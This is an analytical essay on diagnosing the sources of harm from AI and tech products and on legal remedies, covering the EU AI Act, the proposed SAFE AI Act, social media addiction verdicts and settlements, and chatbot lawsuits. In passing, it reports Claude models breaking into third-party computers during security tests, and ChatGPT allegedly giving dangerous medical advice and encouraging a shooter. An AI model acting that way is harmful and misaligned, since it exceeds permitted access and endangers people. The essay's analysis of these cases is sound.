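| Source of the fault | Remedy | Sign that the diagnosis was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method | Test it before use, then repair or replace it | A more accurate system does the same harm |
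| Data | Correct the labels or collect the missing records | The new data make no difference |
| Proxy | Train on a better target | The harm remains under the new target, or the owner goes back to the old one without a good reason |
| Purpose | Prohibit it | Products sold for acceptable purposes do the same harm |
| Incentive | Make the company pay for the harm, or bind its competitors to the same rule | Companies without the incentive do the same harm, or it continues once the incentive has gone |

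ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, is an example of how to use the table. Hoffmann cites a Chicago evaluation that found it led to about 70 police dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers then reached emergency callers later and were less likely to make an arrest. If most of the alerts were false alarms, a better detector would help. If most were real shots, a perfect detector would still take up much of the officers' time, and the fault would lie in the decision to send a car to every alert.

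Replacing a proxy with a new target also tests whether the owner wanted what the proxy stood for. When the hospital program's maker and outside researchers changed its target, most of the measured bias disappeared. Suppose the hypothetical bank retrains its program on graded phone calls and finds that it chooses better staff, but returns to the twelve-month mark because the new hires ask for part-time hours. In that case, the twelve-month mark was serving the bank's purpose all along.

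Incentives are the hardest to diagnose, because a penalty can fail simply by being too small. Suppose a feature earns a company $200 million a year and does $500 million of harm to its users. If only a tenth of that harm leads to successful claims, the company pays $50 million and still gains $150 million. A company that cared only about money would keep the feature, and an observer might wrongly conclude that liability has no effect. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell (1998) showed that damages should be divided by the chance of having to pay, which here multiplies them by ten. Keeping the feature would then cost the company the full $500 million, so it would drop it.

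There is little evidence about which remedies work. Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to classify 6,893 database entries by how organisations and authorities had responded to an AI incident. They didn't test whether the responses reduced harm, or whether companies did what they announced. Their categories include avoidance and denial, which they argue can prolong the harm by delaying the information that regulators and courts need.

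### Where legislators draw the line

The European Union's AI Act has rules against certain purposes and rules against poor performance. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to a European Commission announcement that month. A seller can't comply by improving the fake pictures, because the law forbids the product's purpose. If fake nudes keep appearing at the same rate but come from general image editors, legislators will need to look at those editors' safeguards as well.

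The duties for high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, mostly require them to be accurate and robust enough for their intended use. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Accuracy requirements alone would do little about a bad proxy, since the bank's program could meet them while still aiming at the twelve-month mark.

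The Act's record-keeping duties, which are part of the same postponed rules, could do more to reveal such a fault. Providers will have to document a high-risk system's main design choices, including what it is designed to optimise, and keep the documentation for ten years. Providers and deployers will also have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The documentation would give an investigator the training objective, which incident reports almost never contain. But six months is short compared with the year the bank took to notice that it was losing good carers. By then it could lawfully have deleted the logs of the first applications.

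Hoffmann also wants incident reports to be compulsory and to include details of the system involved. Reporting rules have changed after disasters before. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*, the US Food and Drug Administration restructured its requirements for radiation equipment after the overdoses.

In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The liability rule would address part of Matthias's worry, because developers could no longer escape liability by saying they never meant the model to act that way. It would suit cases like the break-ins by Claude models during security tests, where the owners of the affected computers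 had no contract with Anthropic. The rule's reference to third parties suggests that it would do less for users harmed by their own chatbots, who are behind many of the current lawsuits.

### Design features on trial

American courts are already hearing thousands of cases about the design of social media. Individuals, school districts and governments allege that companies knowingly tried to addict children, contributing to anxiety, depression and suicide. The companies deny this and say they have acted to make their apps safe for young people, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Because a federal law known as Section 230 protects online companies from liability for what other people post, the plaintiffs focus on features the companies built themselves, such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically,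 and infinite scroll, a feed with no end.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman named Kaley. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. By Polinsky and Shavell's rule, doubling the damages is enough only if about half of the harm leads to successful claims. YouTube argued that it isn't a social media platform, and both companies argued that the case intruded on Section 230's protection. The judge denied them a new trial in June, and both gave notice of appeal in July.

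The verdict concerns one person's injuries and doesn't establish how much harm these features do to young people in general. Scientific American describes mixed research, including some evidence that the effect is roughly like that of gambling and some that moderate users report higher well-being than non-users. A trial also couldn't separate the features from the posts as neatly as the legal argument does, because an endless feed holds people only if the videos interest them. Some of Meta's harshest critics were uneasy about the outcome too. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand What* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company" but warns people who welcomed the verdicts.

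The second Los Angeles trial ended without a verdict. Two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., said they had started using YouTube as early as age 3 and the other platforms at around 9. TikTok and YouTube settled with both of them first, and Meta had done so by 30 October. Snap, the last defendant, settled during jury selection, as Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026) reported on 2 November. Settlements compensate people sooner, but they don't decide who was at fault, so treating liability as the whole of responsibility leaves that question open.

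The largest settlement came in August, when Meta ended lawsuits by nearly every American state. The states had accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about the risks. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, according to MLex (2026), and up to $5 billion more if other major companies adopt the same safety changes. The changes include daily time limits for teenagers, limits on night-time use and independent audits. Teenagers' default feed will also no longer be ranked by an algorithm, and they will be able to turn off autoplay, according to Techlicious.

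Lawyers are now making similar claims about chatbots. On 14 October 2026, eight states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the allegations resemble those against Meta. In the same week, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

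An important early ruling came in May 2025, in a Florida case against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. The judge let the mother's product-defect claims go ahead where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. The defendants later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

Some chatbot cases concern the model's answers rather than engagement. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a claim that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for a woman to come off the medicine that controlled her seizures, and that she died. If the allegation is true, the fault may be bad medical advice, which calls for better testing or a refusal to answer. Removing the features that keep people chatting would not have helped her. In another case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged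 the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That defence is about what the company could foresee, so a court would have to examine what OpenAI knew about how its model responds to talk of violence.

### Repairing a tool whose purpose is the problem

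People who assess harms often make the mistake of repairing a tool when the trouble lies in what its owner wants. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) accuses the states that settled with Meta of this. Meta sells young people's attention to advertisers, and on this view a design that holds their attention is "the business model working as intended". If Meta gives up autoplay but still profits from every extra minute, it has a reason to find another way to hold their attention.

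The payment is small relative to Meta's revenue, which supports the criticism. The guaranteed $12.1 billion comes to about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of the $201 billion that Newsday gives as Meta's revenue in 2025. The time limits partly address the criticism, because Meta earns nothing by making the app harder to put down once a teenager has reached the daily limit. Meta still has that incentive before teenagers reach the limit, and with adults.

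The settlement is also meant to change what competitors do. Meta (2026) argues that the protections will be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. This argument is convenient for Meta but plausible, because if only one company restricts its app, it may lose users to its rivals without reducing the time those users spend online.

For a study of the 2020 US election by Guess and colleagues (2023), Meta gave thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for about three months. Most of the settlement's terms last ten years, so researchers could study such a feed's effects on teenagers over a much longer period. But if Meta introduces all the changes at once, nobody will be able to tell whether the feed, the time limits or the autoplay switch made the difference. Introducing them at different times for randomly chosen groups of users would solve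 this at little cost.

### Excusing a defective tool because people chose to use it

The opposite mistake is to excuse a maker because the user made a choice. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The company answered that his "misuse" had caused or contributed to the harm, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Those points could matter to a court, but they don't settle whether the product was defective, because a company that offers a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people can expect some of them to be young and in despair.

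An American court heard the same argument about cars in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968). A driver said that the design of his steering column had made his injuries in a head-on collision worse, and General Motors replied that it didn't make cars for colliding. The court held that collisions were foreseeable and that carmakers must take reasonable care to limit the injuries. An assessor can likewise ask whether the maker of any AI system could foresee the use, and whether it had a realistic alternative design that would have reduced the harm.

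The answer will sometimes favour the maker. Hoffmann points out that a language model prevented from writing fraudulent emails will probably refuse some honest ones, so a general tool can be made only so safe before it becomes useless. Finding a defect also does not clear the user. In most American states, a court can find that a car was badly designed and that its driver was speeding, and reduce the damages by the driver's share of the fault.
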